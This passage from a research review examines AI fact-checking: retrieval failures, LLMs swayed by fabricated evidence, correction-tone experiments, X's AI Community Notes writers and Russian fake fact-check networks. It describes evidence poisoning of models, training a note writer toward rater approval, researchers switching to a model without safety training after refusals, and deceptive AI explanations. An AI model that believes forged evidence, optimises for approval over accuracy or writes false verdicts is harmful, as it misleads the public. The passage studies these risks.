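| Results of one search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Results of up to two searches | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Evidence from the dataset's annotators | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, the model did far worse with search results than with no evidence. Because the model and prompt stayed the same, Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Their Llama results support this, since replacing search results with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

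But a model can reason well and still score low in this test. According to the published prompts, Llama had to judge whether the evidence confirmed or contradicted the claim. If Claude's prompt was similar and the search found nothing useful, Claude followed its instructions by answering "not enough information", but this counted as an error whenever the dataset's label was "supports" or "refutes". The 81% score without evidence may also overstate how well the model would judge a new rumour, because AVeriTeC dates from 2023 and the model could have learned about some of its claims in training.

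The labels are also uncertain. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 apparent errors, and both rated the dataset's label wrong or debatable in 38% of cases. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise. On ClimateCheck, Claude got only one more claim right with the annotators' evidence.

### When the evidence is fabricated

The searches in that study failed by accident, whereas *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when someone deliberately fabricates evidence to support a false claim. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to create 4,800 false claims from real news articles in eight subject areas, along with supporting evidence, which the model then revised to make more credible. Human experts rated the finished evidence's credibility at 3.79 out of 5 on average.

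Seven set-ups, including the same model with its reasoning switched off, then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Wan and colleagues call this rating the model's belief. The claims came in three levels of difficulty, and the table shows average ratings for the hardest, which distorted the original news only subtly.

| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Revised evidence |
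|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts had little effect and slightly lowered the belief ratings of three of the models. The revised evidence moved every average from the disbelieving half of the scale to the believing half. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0%, but percentages can mislead on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's rating of the easiest claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, and still ended just below the midpoint.

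With revised evidence, GPT-5 gave the hardest health claims an average of 3.21 and the hardest sports claims 4.08, perhaps because it had more background knowledge that contradicted the false health claims. Revising the evidence also raised scores for false claims from 16 existing datasets, not just those invented for the experiment. GPT-5's average for these claims rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five rounds of revision.

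Switching on reasoning did not help Qwen-turbo, which then gave the hardest claims higher ratings. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may prioritise consistency with the evidence they are given over knowledge from their training. That is plausible, but they compared reasoning on and off in only one model. GPT-5 was the strongest model they tested, and newer ones may do better.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a model asked to weigh a claim against its evidence should normally raise its rating when the evidence looks good. The human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and the hardest claims stay close to real news, so a model may have no knowledge that contradicts them. But this is a serious weakness in a verdict generator, because a verdict that accurately reported the fabricated evidence would still pass a faithfulness check.

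The fabricated evidence changed the models' advice as well as their ratings. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the evidence. GPT-5 changed its advice in 29% of cases, often from cautious to riskier, and the larger Qwen2.5 model changed its advice in 37.6%. A single revised item raised GPT-5's average rating by 85.4%, so one fabricated page among a system's search results could be enough to mislead it.

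## Whether restyled corrections change beliefs

Raters slightly preferred VerMouth's restyled verdicts for social-media and emotional claims, but nobody measured whether those verdicts changed beliefs. Other researchers have varied the tone of a correction and then asked people what they believed, in one experiment with bystanders and another with people who had chosen to share a false story. Both found little sign that a gentler tone makes a correction more convincing.

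### Kind, neutral and rude replies

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme about milk. It claimed that pasteurisation "kills the nutrients in raw milk". One group saw the meme alone. Three other groups also saw two replies from other users, with links to American health agencies. The replies gave each group the same facts in a different tone:

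- The neutral version began "This isn't true" and explained that pasteurising milk doesn't affect its nutrients.
- The affirming version began "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true."
- The rude version told the person who had posted the meme not to be "stupid" and, in the second reply, called them an idiot.

All three versions reduced belief in the claim, and Bode and colleagues found no difference between them. The second reply also mentioned that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. This reduced the belief that raw milk is safe to drink, although the meme had not mentioned safety. A short correction can therefore reduce belief in a related error as well as the original one.

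The insulting replies made people think the original post was less civil too, though its wording never changed. The affirming replies seemed no more civil to readers than the neutral ones.

Each group had only about 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. The participants were also watching someone else being corrected, and few people have strong feelings about pasteurisation. Bode and colleagues suggest that tone may matter more for the person corrected, or on emotional and partisan subjects. VerMouth's emotional replies are meant for those situations.

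### Correcting the person who shared the claim

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tested corrections on people who had shown some commitment to a false story. They showed 2,228 Americans published political headlines, half of them false, until they said they would share a false one. The 1,589 who did then imagined receiving a public reply.

Half of the participants saw a direct reply, which said the article was "definitely not true", and the other half saw a hedged one, which began "I'm not sure about this article". Every reply mentioned a fact-check by the website Snopes. The participants then wrote an answer, and other people rated how far each answer accepted or resisted the correction.

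The table shows how hedging affected the results. A positive coefficient means hedging raised the score, and a negative one means hedging lowered it.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply seemed aggressive | 1 to 7 | −0.30 | below 0.001 |
| The reply seemed polite | 1 to 7 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| The answer accepted the correction | 1 to 7 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| The answer resisted the correction | 1 to 7 | 0.02 | 0.408 |
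| The article now seemed less accurate | 1 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.456 |

Participants noticed the softer wording, but it had no clear effect on what they believed. Martel and colleagues warn that failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none. Still, the margin of error on the belief coefficient is about 0.06 either way, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The experiment also compared a brief explanation with a more detailed one and again found no clear difference in belief. The detailed version added only that the story came from a website that deliberately makes up false stories, and participants did not find it more informative.

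On average, participants said the article now seemed somewhat less accurate than they had first thought. However, everyone in this part of the experiment received a correction, so there was no uncorrected group to compare them with.

Real users may react differently when strangers can see the exchange. In a field experiment, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, replied with links to fact-checks to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Afterwards, the users' retweets came from lower-quality sources, were more partisan and contained more toxic language. The corrections had no significant effect on posts the users wrote themselves.

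Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to how they look to others. The effect seems to have been small. According to a summary on the study site 1cademy, average retweet quality fell by between 1% and 1.4%.

These results concern what people shared later, so they do not show whether the users still believed the original story. The corrections may also have helped other people who read the exchange. But the results do suggest a risk in sending corrections automatically to large numbers of users.

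### What empathy might add

The argument for empathy is that people become defensive when a correction threatens their identity or view of the world. Martel and colleagues trace this advice to a 2012 article by Lewandowsky and co-authors, which researchers also cite in favour of explanations. They also mention a study of Reddit discussions that found hedging was more common in persuasive arguments. That study was observational, so the more persuasive writers may have differed in other ways.

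The experiments support part of this argument. Participants found hedged replies less aggressive and thought slightly better of the person who wrote them. There is much less evidence for the next step, that someone who feels less attacked will change their mind.

Neither experiment tested much empathy, though. "I'm not sure about this article" expresses doubt rather than sympathy, and "I know it can be super confusing" shows much less sympathy than condolences would. Kindness may also have benefits that neither experiment measured. Bode and colleagues point out that some people may be more willing to correct others if they can do so kindly.

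### When politeness hides the correction

Softer wording can also leave readers unsure whether a statement is false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. The workers read chatbot answers to a student who had repeated a false statement while asking for search terms on a topic.

Each participant saw five answers, all of one of four kinds. The first kind said outright that the statement was wrong. The second used only indirect wording, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The third praised or confirmed the statement before disputing it indirectly, and the fourth only praised or confirmed it. Participants rated the accuracy of each statement before and after reading the answer.

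Among English and German speakers, only the explicit answers reliably lowered belief in the false statements. After reading explicit answers, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect answers with no praise, both groups did so about 29% of the time.

The results differed for Chinese speakers, whose ratings changed significantly in the right direction only after answers that began with praise or confirmation and then pushed back indirectly. The difference may be cultural, but the Chinese speakers were also more highly educated. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group contained only about 25 people, so chance could explain some of the difference.

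Even explicit answers left more than half of the English and German ratings uncorrected. The answers averaged almost 47 lines, and only two or three of those contained any pushback. A fact-check verdict is much shorter, so readers are less likely to miss the correction. The participants were also looking for search terms and had not asked whether the statement was true.

The researchers also studied how seven language models respond to false statements in five languages. When someone asked for sources or study materials, 65.3% of the answers contained some pushback, and 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. Most models pushed back more often when asked directly whether a statement was true, a task closer to what a verdict generator does.

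*Pushback in a Haystack* did not test praise combined with an explicit refutation, because the models rarely wrote such answers. But Bode and colleagues tested a similar combination, an affirming reply that expressed understanding and then said "this isn't true", and it worked as well as the neutral reply. For English and German readers at least, the safest approach is probably to add sympathy to a plain denial without softening the denial.

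Restyled verdicts don't always follow this approach. Some of the Pfizer verdicts adapted to readers' personalities left out the denial. VerMouth's editors could add "yes, you're right, but", which puts the agreement first, so the correction after it needs to be especially clear.

### How AI writers join Community Notes

The largest real-world use of AI-written corrections is in X's Community Notes, which admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

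Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can apply to run an AI writer, as long as the account is not already a Community Notes contributor. The process works as follows:

1. The writer receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot something like "@grok is this true?"
2. It submits trial notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a test for harassment and abuse. Another model, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether people will find the notes helpful, based on whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions.
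3. If enough notes pass, the writer can submit notes for human contributors to rate. These notes carry a label saying that AI wrote them.
4. The writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

The entry tests don't check whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. A false note with a working link and a neutral tone could pass them all, so accuracy depends on the writer's own checks and on the people who rate the notes.

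### How agreement decides what people see

X does not simply count votes, since a large group with one political outlook could then control the results. It looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Each contributor rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then tries to predict every rating with this formula, as given by Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*:

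$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, $\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems after allowing for the other terms.

The program infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings. In practice, negative values of $f_u$ correspond roughly to the political left and positive values to the right.

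For a note with a viewpoint of 0.8, the last term of the formula raises the predicted rating by 0.4 for a user at 0.5 and lowers it by 0.4 for a user at −0.5. If only people on the right like the note, users' viewpoints explain the ratings and $i_n$ stays low, but if people on the left like it too, viewpoint cannot explain the ratings and $i_n$ rises.

To appear publicly, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also meet other conditions, such as having enough helpful ratings compared with unhelpful ones.

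The program deliberately pulls $i_n$ towards zero when a note has few ratings, so that a handful of enthusiasts cannot get it published. Laprevotte shows that the effect is approximately:

$$i_n=\bar r\times\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

The number of ratings is *k*, and $\bar r$ is the average amount by which they exceed what the other terms predict. The note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40 if $\bar r$ is 0.6, and 36 if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

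Many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main model's other conditions but scored below 0.40. About a third had good enough ratings but needed more of them. X publishes only around 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and people rated them about as helpful as the notes that only X's current system published.

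The approval rule measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it can block an accurate note on a divisive subject and could publish a false one that appeals to both sides. Simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they target. On some subjects, the rule does seem to select accurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate, but those notes were written before X admitted AI writers.

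### Whether people find AI notes helpful

Studies disagree about whether AI notes are more likely to appear than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 31,464 AI notes from the first seven months. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

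| Study | Period | AI notes shown publicly | Human notes shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which posts the notes covered. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. In the R Street Institute data, people also classed the post as "not misleading" in nearly 18% of their notes, an option that AI writers do not have.

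Li and Bakker avoided some of these problems by using one set of posts, but on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. Human notes therefore had more time to collect ratings. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

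Li and Bakker report that the AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but the size of the advantage varied with viewpoint. In a version of their analysis that divides raters into three groups, it was 0.098 for neutral raters, 0.095 for those on the left and only 0.012 for those on the right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters could see that AI had written the notes, which may have influenced some of them.

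The reasons raters gave help show what kind of tone works on X. The table gives the percentage of raters who chose each reason, averaged over posts that had both kinds of note. Raters could choose the first two reasons if they found a note helpful or somewhat helpful, and the others if they found it somewhat helpful or unhelpful.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
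| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on sources and neutral language, though they were longer and harder to read. These notes were not sympathetic replies like VerMouth's. Community Notes favours a detached style, because ClaimOpinion screens notes for opinions and the approval rule requires support from people with different views. An AI writer's success there is therefore weak evidence of how well an emotional reply would work.

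The AI writer's main weakness was correcting posts that did not need correction. It sometimes took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally. The program has to detect when no correction is needed, so more careful wording would not fix this.

Since February 2026, X has also used its Grok model to draft "collaborative notes" and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision usually improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached helpful status. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. However, 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note.

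### Accuracy and reach

Raters in Li and Bakker's study called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, and the small difference in the table is not statistically significant. These ratings are the raters' opinions and do not independently verify the notes' accuracy.

Journalists have found clear mistakes in AI-written notes. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes notes that wrongly treated Donald Trump as a former president. Raters did not approve them. Another draft falsely claimed that an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved this one either, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

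The approval rule worked as intended in that case, but the error still spread. Contributors have to see a draft to rate it, and anyone who sees it can copy it. CJR also reports that the AI writer later acknowledged its mistake, but by then the screenshots had circulated.

AI notes have since become much more common. In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the publicly visible notes each day. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of these notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and warned that a small group of operators now had great influence over fact-checking on X.

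SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, also built the Community Writer, an AI system that writes corrective notes on the platform. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026, and that those notes received 55% of all views of public notes. The Community Writer has to pass the same entry tests as other AI writers and has no special access to posts, and its code is public.

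The company also trains the Community Writer towards approval, using past Community Notes data to teach one of its writing models what people find helpful. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and the system deletes published drafts when early ratings are poor. These steps save raters' time but, like MisinfoCorrect's rewards, they may teach the system what raters like without making it more accurate. One safeguard compares notes with screenshots of their linked sources, but only for posts with images or video.

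AI writers have increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues found that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note. When the Community Writer and another writer both covered a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

More notes probably reduce sharing of misleading posts. In earlier research cited by Miller and colleagues, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. That research predates AI writers, and it measured sharing rather than belief. The best evidence on belief is still the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, which used notes written by people.

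## How the same pipeline produces false content

To build a dataset of replies to misleading posts, Russo and colleagues also needed the posts. They had ChatGPT write these from claims that Full Fact had checked, which avoided the privacy problems of collecting real people's posts and meant the dataset would not shrink as users deleted theirs. The dataset, VerMouth, contains 11,990 invented posts and 11,990 verdicts that answer them. Many of the posts repeat false or misleading claims, although Full Fact had found some of the claims correct.

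Of the posts, 1,838 are in a general social-media style, one for each claim. The other 10,152 also express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and some include an invented personal story, like the bereavement in the post about vaccine liability.

### Editing posts to be convincing

The annotators who corrected the verdicts also corrected the posts, but under different rules. If ChatGPT wrote a post that contradicted the claim, they had to rewrite it so that it made the claim. In one example from their guidelines, the claim was that wearing masks causes dementia and hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), but ChatGPT wrote a "false info alert" telling people that masks cause neither. Annotators also had to change or remove hashtags that contradicted a post, such as one about vaccines saving lives on a post that says vaccines don't work.

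Invented details were usually unwelcome, but the annotators could keep any that made a post more convincing. One of Full Fact's claims mentioned "almost 300" people under 18, and ChatGPT changed this to 291. Russo and colleagues considered the change useful because a precise number makes the post's writer seem knowledgeable.

The emotion also had to be believable. Few people would be happy about deaths from a vaccine, so the guidelines suggest making the post's author happy that others are "finally seeing the truth" about the deaths. Assuming ChatGPT tried every emotion with every claim, the annotators discarded 876 posts that they could not fix, of which 311 were happy and only 33 fearful. Fear evidently suits the claims that Full Fact checks better than happiness does.

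Russo and colleagues had good reason to do this, since a model trained only on bland posts would be poorly prepared for real ones. But the same chatbot and the same two annotators produced both the misinformation and the corrections, starting from the same website. The table compares the two tasks. HTER is the number of changes the annotators made per word of the edited text.

| | Posts | Verdicts |
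|---|---|---|
| Text that ChatGPT rewrote | Full Fact's wording of the claim | Full Fact's verdict |
| What the edited text had to match | The claim, true or false | Full Fact's verdict |
| Invented details | Could stay if they helped the post | Had to go if provably false |
| HTER, social-media style | 0.028 | 0.275 |
| HTER, emotional style | 0.059 | 0.318 |
| Share edited, social-media style | About 19% | 91.4% |
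| Share edited, emotional style | About 68% | 96.3% of 2,609 |
| Processed per hour, social-media style | 250 | 150 |
| Processed per hour, emotional style | 200 | 70 |

### How much of the gap is the cost of truth

Annotators made less than one change to the average social-media post and about three to the average emotional one, compared with 14 and 18 for the verdicts. Russo and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to make verdicts truthful, which meant dealing with calls to action, invented information and repeated phrases. But only the invented information affects whether a verdict is true. The guidelines tell annotators to delete "Let's focus on promoting peaceful and respectful discourse", for example, because it is vague rather than false.

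Russo and colleagues do not break down the edits by reason, so the exact share of the gap due to each reason is unknown. Some of their other figures suggest that much of the gap comes from the stricter rules on tone and repetition.

HTER counts every deleted word as a change, so cutting the stock phrase "I understand your concern about" from a reply counts as five changes. In a reply of 51 words after editing, the average length for the social-media style, that alone adds 0.10 to the score, more than a third of the average score. The annotators cut many such phrases from the verdicts, where repetition fell by more than a third. In the social-media posts, repetition fell by only about 5%, and in the emotional posts it didn't fall at all.

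The annotators' speed also suggests this. They worked through social-media posts and social-media verdicts at almost the same pace, about two words a second, despite making far more changes to the verdicts, so many of those changes were probably quick deletions. Emotional verdicts took longer, at about one word a second. Since they started from the same Full Fact verdicts as the social-media ones, the extra work was probably more about getting the sympathy right than correcting facts, although ChatGPT may also have invented more when replying to an emotional post.

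However, HTER misses much of the work needed to make a text accurate. If an annotator checks a statement and finds it correct, they change nothing, so the score is zero. The experts who edited replies to hateful posts spent far longer on each one than VerMouth's annotators did, partly because they also marked the evidence, yet they made fewer changes per word.

Most of the work also came before ChatGPT wrote anything, since one of Full Fact's verdicts can take hours or days of checking. The posts required no such checking, so an annotator could approve more of them in an hour than a fact-checker could investigate in several months.

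Some propagandists already exploit this imbalance. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that sends false stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers to use up their time. The stories can do this even if nobody believes them, as long as somebody has to check them.

### Where truth enters the pipeline

A verdict pipeline can get true information from the source article, the conclusion given to the writer, and the human reviewer. The table shows what happens when each is false or missing.

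| Where truth enters | If it is false | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source article | The verdict accurately reports something untrue. | The model relies on its training, which may be wrong or out of date. |
| Conclusion given to the writer | The verdict argues for the wrong side. | The model decides for itself and is sometimes wrong. |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer "corrects" true statements, as with the post about masks. | Mistakes from the earlier steps reach the reader. |

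All of these can happen by accident, as they have in several of the systems described earlier. Someone who wants false content can also cause them deliberately, and how easy this is to detect depends on which part has changed.

If a writer has an accurate fact-check article but must argue that a false claim is true, the verdict will contradict its source. Readers can see the contradiction if they open the article. Software that checks whether the article supports the verdict has a good chance of catching it, but a measure of word overlap could miss it, as it does with the false verdict on vaccine liability. Systems that receive their conclusion in advance, like those in the CheckThat! competition, are vulnerable to this error.

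A verdict that agrees with a false source passes a faithfulness check. The evidence that Wan and colleagues fabricated is one example of such a source.

The source can be a forgery or an authority that doesn't deserve to be the standard of truth. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes Coronafake, a Russian state-sponsored project that asked the public to collect news reports contradicting official accounts of the pandemic, including the number of casualties. By that standard, an accurate report counts as fake if the official number is too low. Automated systems that judge claims by whether they agree with a trusted source work similarly.

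Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. The system that copied two sentences about *The Light* and left out Full Fact's main point did this by accident, but a person could make the same selection deliberately.

This is probably the hardest kind of false verdict to detect, because only someone who knows what else the article contains can see the problem.

An accurate fact-check can also be used to mislead. According to Asmolov, fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government pointed to AI-modified images of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. An altered image is a good reason to distrust that image, but it doesn't show that the protest was staged.

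Restyling a verdict does not prevent false content. A reply can begin with the same condolences whether the next sentence is true or false, and an annotator who checks only for warmth and politeness would approve both versions.

### Rewriting misinformation for different audiences

Researchers studied machine-written misinformation well before VerMouth. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced Grover, a model that could write an entire news article from details such as a headline. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. Grover was also better at detecting its own articles than the other detectors its developers tried. Because it worked without a source article, it had to make up the quotations and evidence that a news story needs.

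More recent work starts from material that fact-checkers have already gathered. In *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) wanted to imitate how a rumour changes as it passes between political groups. They took 678 claims that PolitiFact had checked, split equally between true, half true and false. Over three rounds, a language model rewrote each claim from the point of view of a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate, and in later rounds it had access to the earlier versions. This produced 10,170 new claims, 15 for each original.

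The background for these claims came from PolitiFact's articles. To explain why a claim is wrong, a fact-checker usually has to describe why someone might believe it, so the article contains material for both sides. Chong and colleagues used a second model to separate the supporting material from the debunking. They inspected 50 of the results and found no problems in 36. In nine, the supporting material still contained some of the debunking. The standard version of the model that wrote the claims often refused the task, so they used a version without the usual safety training.

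The new claims stayed on the same subject as the originals but departed from their meaning, and their emotional and moral framing suited the persona. They were also harder to read than the originals, which might limit their appeal. The human evaluation covered qualities such as fluency, relevance and how well a claim fitted its persona, so it gives little evidence of whether anyone would have believed the claims.

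Chong and colleagues also tested programs that label claims as true, half true or false. In the worst case, a program's score fell by 49.7% on the rewritten claims. A verdict system that can't recognise a rewritten falsehood may not correct it. Russo mentions evading detection as a possible misuse of this kind of technology.

The drop probably overstates the problem. The programs received the evidence that PolitiFact had gathered about the original claim, and after three rounds of rewriting, that evidence may no longer have been enough to judge the new version. A language model also assigned the "correct" labels, so some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels.

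VerMouth's posts are more conservative. Its annotators had to keep each post close to the claim that Full Fact had checked, because otherwise Full Fact's verdict would no longer have applied to the post.

### Fake fact-checks in circulation

People published fake fact-checks before language models could write them well. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) traces smaller Russian attempts back to 2017. The best-known example is War on Fakes, a website and Telegram channel that Cardiff University says began the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It looks like a debunking site but spreads Russian propaganda, and state media and official accounts have promoted it heavily.

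One of its items compared a video of a wounded child in Mariupol to videos it claimed the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged. DFRLab argues that the format works because people give fact-checkers a moral authority they would not give an openly political source. Readers may therefore give the same authority to a false verdict that looks like a real one.

In April 2025, Russia's foreign ministry unveiled a more ambitious version of the same idea, the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), as an international alliance of fact-checkers. Its acronym differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies independent organisations. The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the GFCN's founders were the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, an organisation under EU sanctions for spreading disinformation and running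 War on Fakes.

DW reviewed several of the network's articles, including one arguing that Romanians were far less supportive of Ukraine than their election result suggested. The article claimed that in a 2024 EU opinion survey, only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% supported Ukraine's EU candidate status. DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. Anyone who opened the survey could find the error, but a verdict generator working from the GFCN article would probably repeat it.

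Another article falsely blamed the Soros family for organising protests against Donald Trump in April 2025, because two of the groups involved had received grants from the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. The groups had received the grants, but DW found that the money was for their general work, that they had dozens of other funders, and that they belonged to a much larger coalition, all of which the article left out.

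A fact-check can also mislead through its choice of claim. Maiquel Rosauro, writing for the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Lupa, examined a GFCN article about a fire in a limousine said to be from Vladimir Putin's motorcade. The article set out to refute a report in the British newspaper *The Sun* that the fire was an assassination attempt, but *The Sun* had not said it was. Even if the GFCN was right that nobody had tried to kill Putin, its article would mislead readers about what the newspaper had reported. A program that checked only the verdict would miss this error in the claim.

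The GFCN was still active in late 2026. It said that Google had blocked its account on 19 November, citing export restrictions and sanctions (Mironov, 2026, *Международные фактчекеры объявили, что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт*, on the Russian state news site Vesti). The network denies being under sanctions, although ANO Dialog, which helped found it, is. Vesti reports that the network will continue publishing on other platforms.

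### What is known about the use of AI

There is much less evidence about whether AI writes any of these fake fact-checks. The head of TASS has said that the GFCN uses "AI technologies to identify false information and its primary sources". Asmolov warns against treating this as independent evidence that such systems are fully working, and TASS is not a neutral source because it co-founded the network. The statement is also about finding false information, not writing verdicts.

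A better-documented case is CopyCop, a covert Russian network of fake news sites. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that in 2024 the network was using AI to copy, translate and edit articles from real news organisations for audiences in the United States, Britain and France. It published more than 19,000 of these articles a month. VerMouth similarly used a model to rewrite Full Fact's verdicts for particular audiences, but its annotators had to keep the meaning, whereas CopyCop used its rewrites to promote pro-Russian views.

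CopyCop has since posed as a fact-checker as well. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, identifies a group of sites that began operating in July 2025 under the name of Truefact, a fictional fact-checking organisation. Some of them published AI-generated material in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, which the network had not used before.

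The disguise was not very thorough. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still had "The World Times" at the top, a name left over from the website template. A French-language Truefact site published a fabricated investigation accusing Moldova's ruling party of planning to interfere in an election. It appeared under a fact-checker's name but wasn't written as a verdict on a claim.

CopyCop also published articles without careful review, leaving the language model's comments in the text. An article about Russian plans to attack Ukraine, on one of its American sites, ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". Other articles included output saying that the model's instructions were unclear. Recorded Future attributes some of these mistakes to the network's use of models without safety training, which may follow instructions less reliably.

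At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, the man who Recorded Future believes runs the network said he had asked TASS for access to its articles so that he could train Western models on them. This would be fine-tuning, the same technique that researchers use to train verdict generators, but with state news articles in place of professional verdicts. It might give a model's writing a Russian slant, but it would not specifically teach the model to explain why a claim is true or false.

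None of these cases involves a model fine-tuned on fact-checkers' verdicts, from VerMouth or any other dataset. That is only weak evidence that nobody has misused such a model, because a finished text rarely reveals how someone trained the model that wrote it. CopyCop's leftover notes, for example, show that a language model wrote the articles, but not what data it was trained on. A propagandist may also have little use for a specialised model, now that general-purpose ones can write verdicts from instructions alone.

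## What false verdicts do to readers

Readers often follow false verdicts about as readily as true ones. Researchers have found this with explanations written to deceive, mistakes by automated fact-checkers, and chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories. None of them tested replies like those in VerMouth, which are single social media messages of 50 to 60 words from a stranger. A false verdict in that form would probably have a smaller effect.

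### A wrong label, with and without an explanation

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separated the effect of a wrong label from the effect of its explanation. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's assessment and could change their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a short explanation. About half of the assessments were deliberately wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

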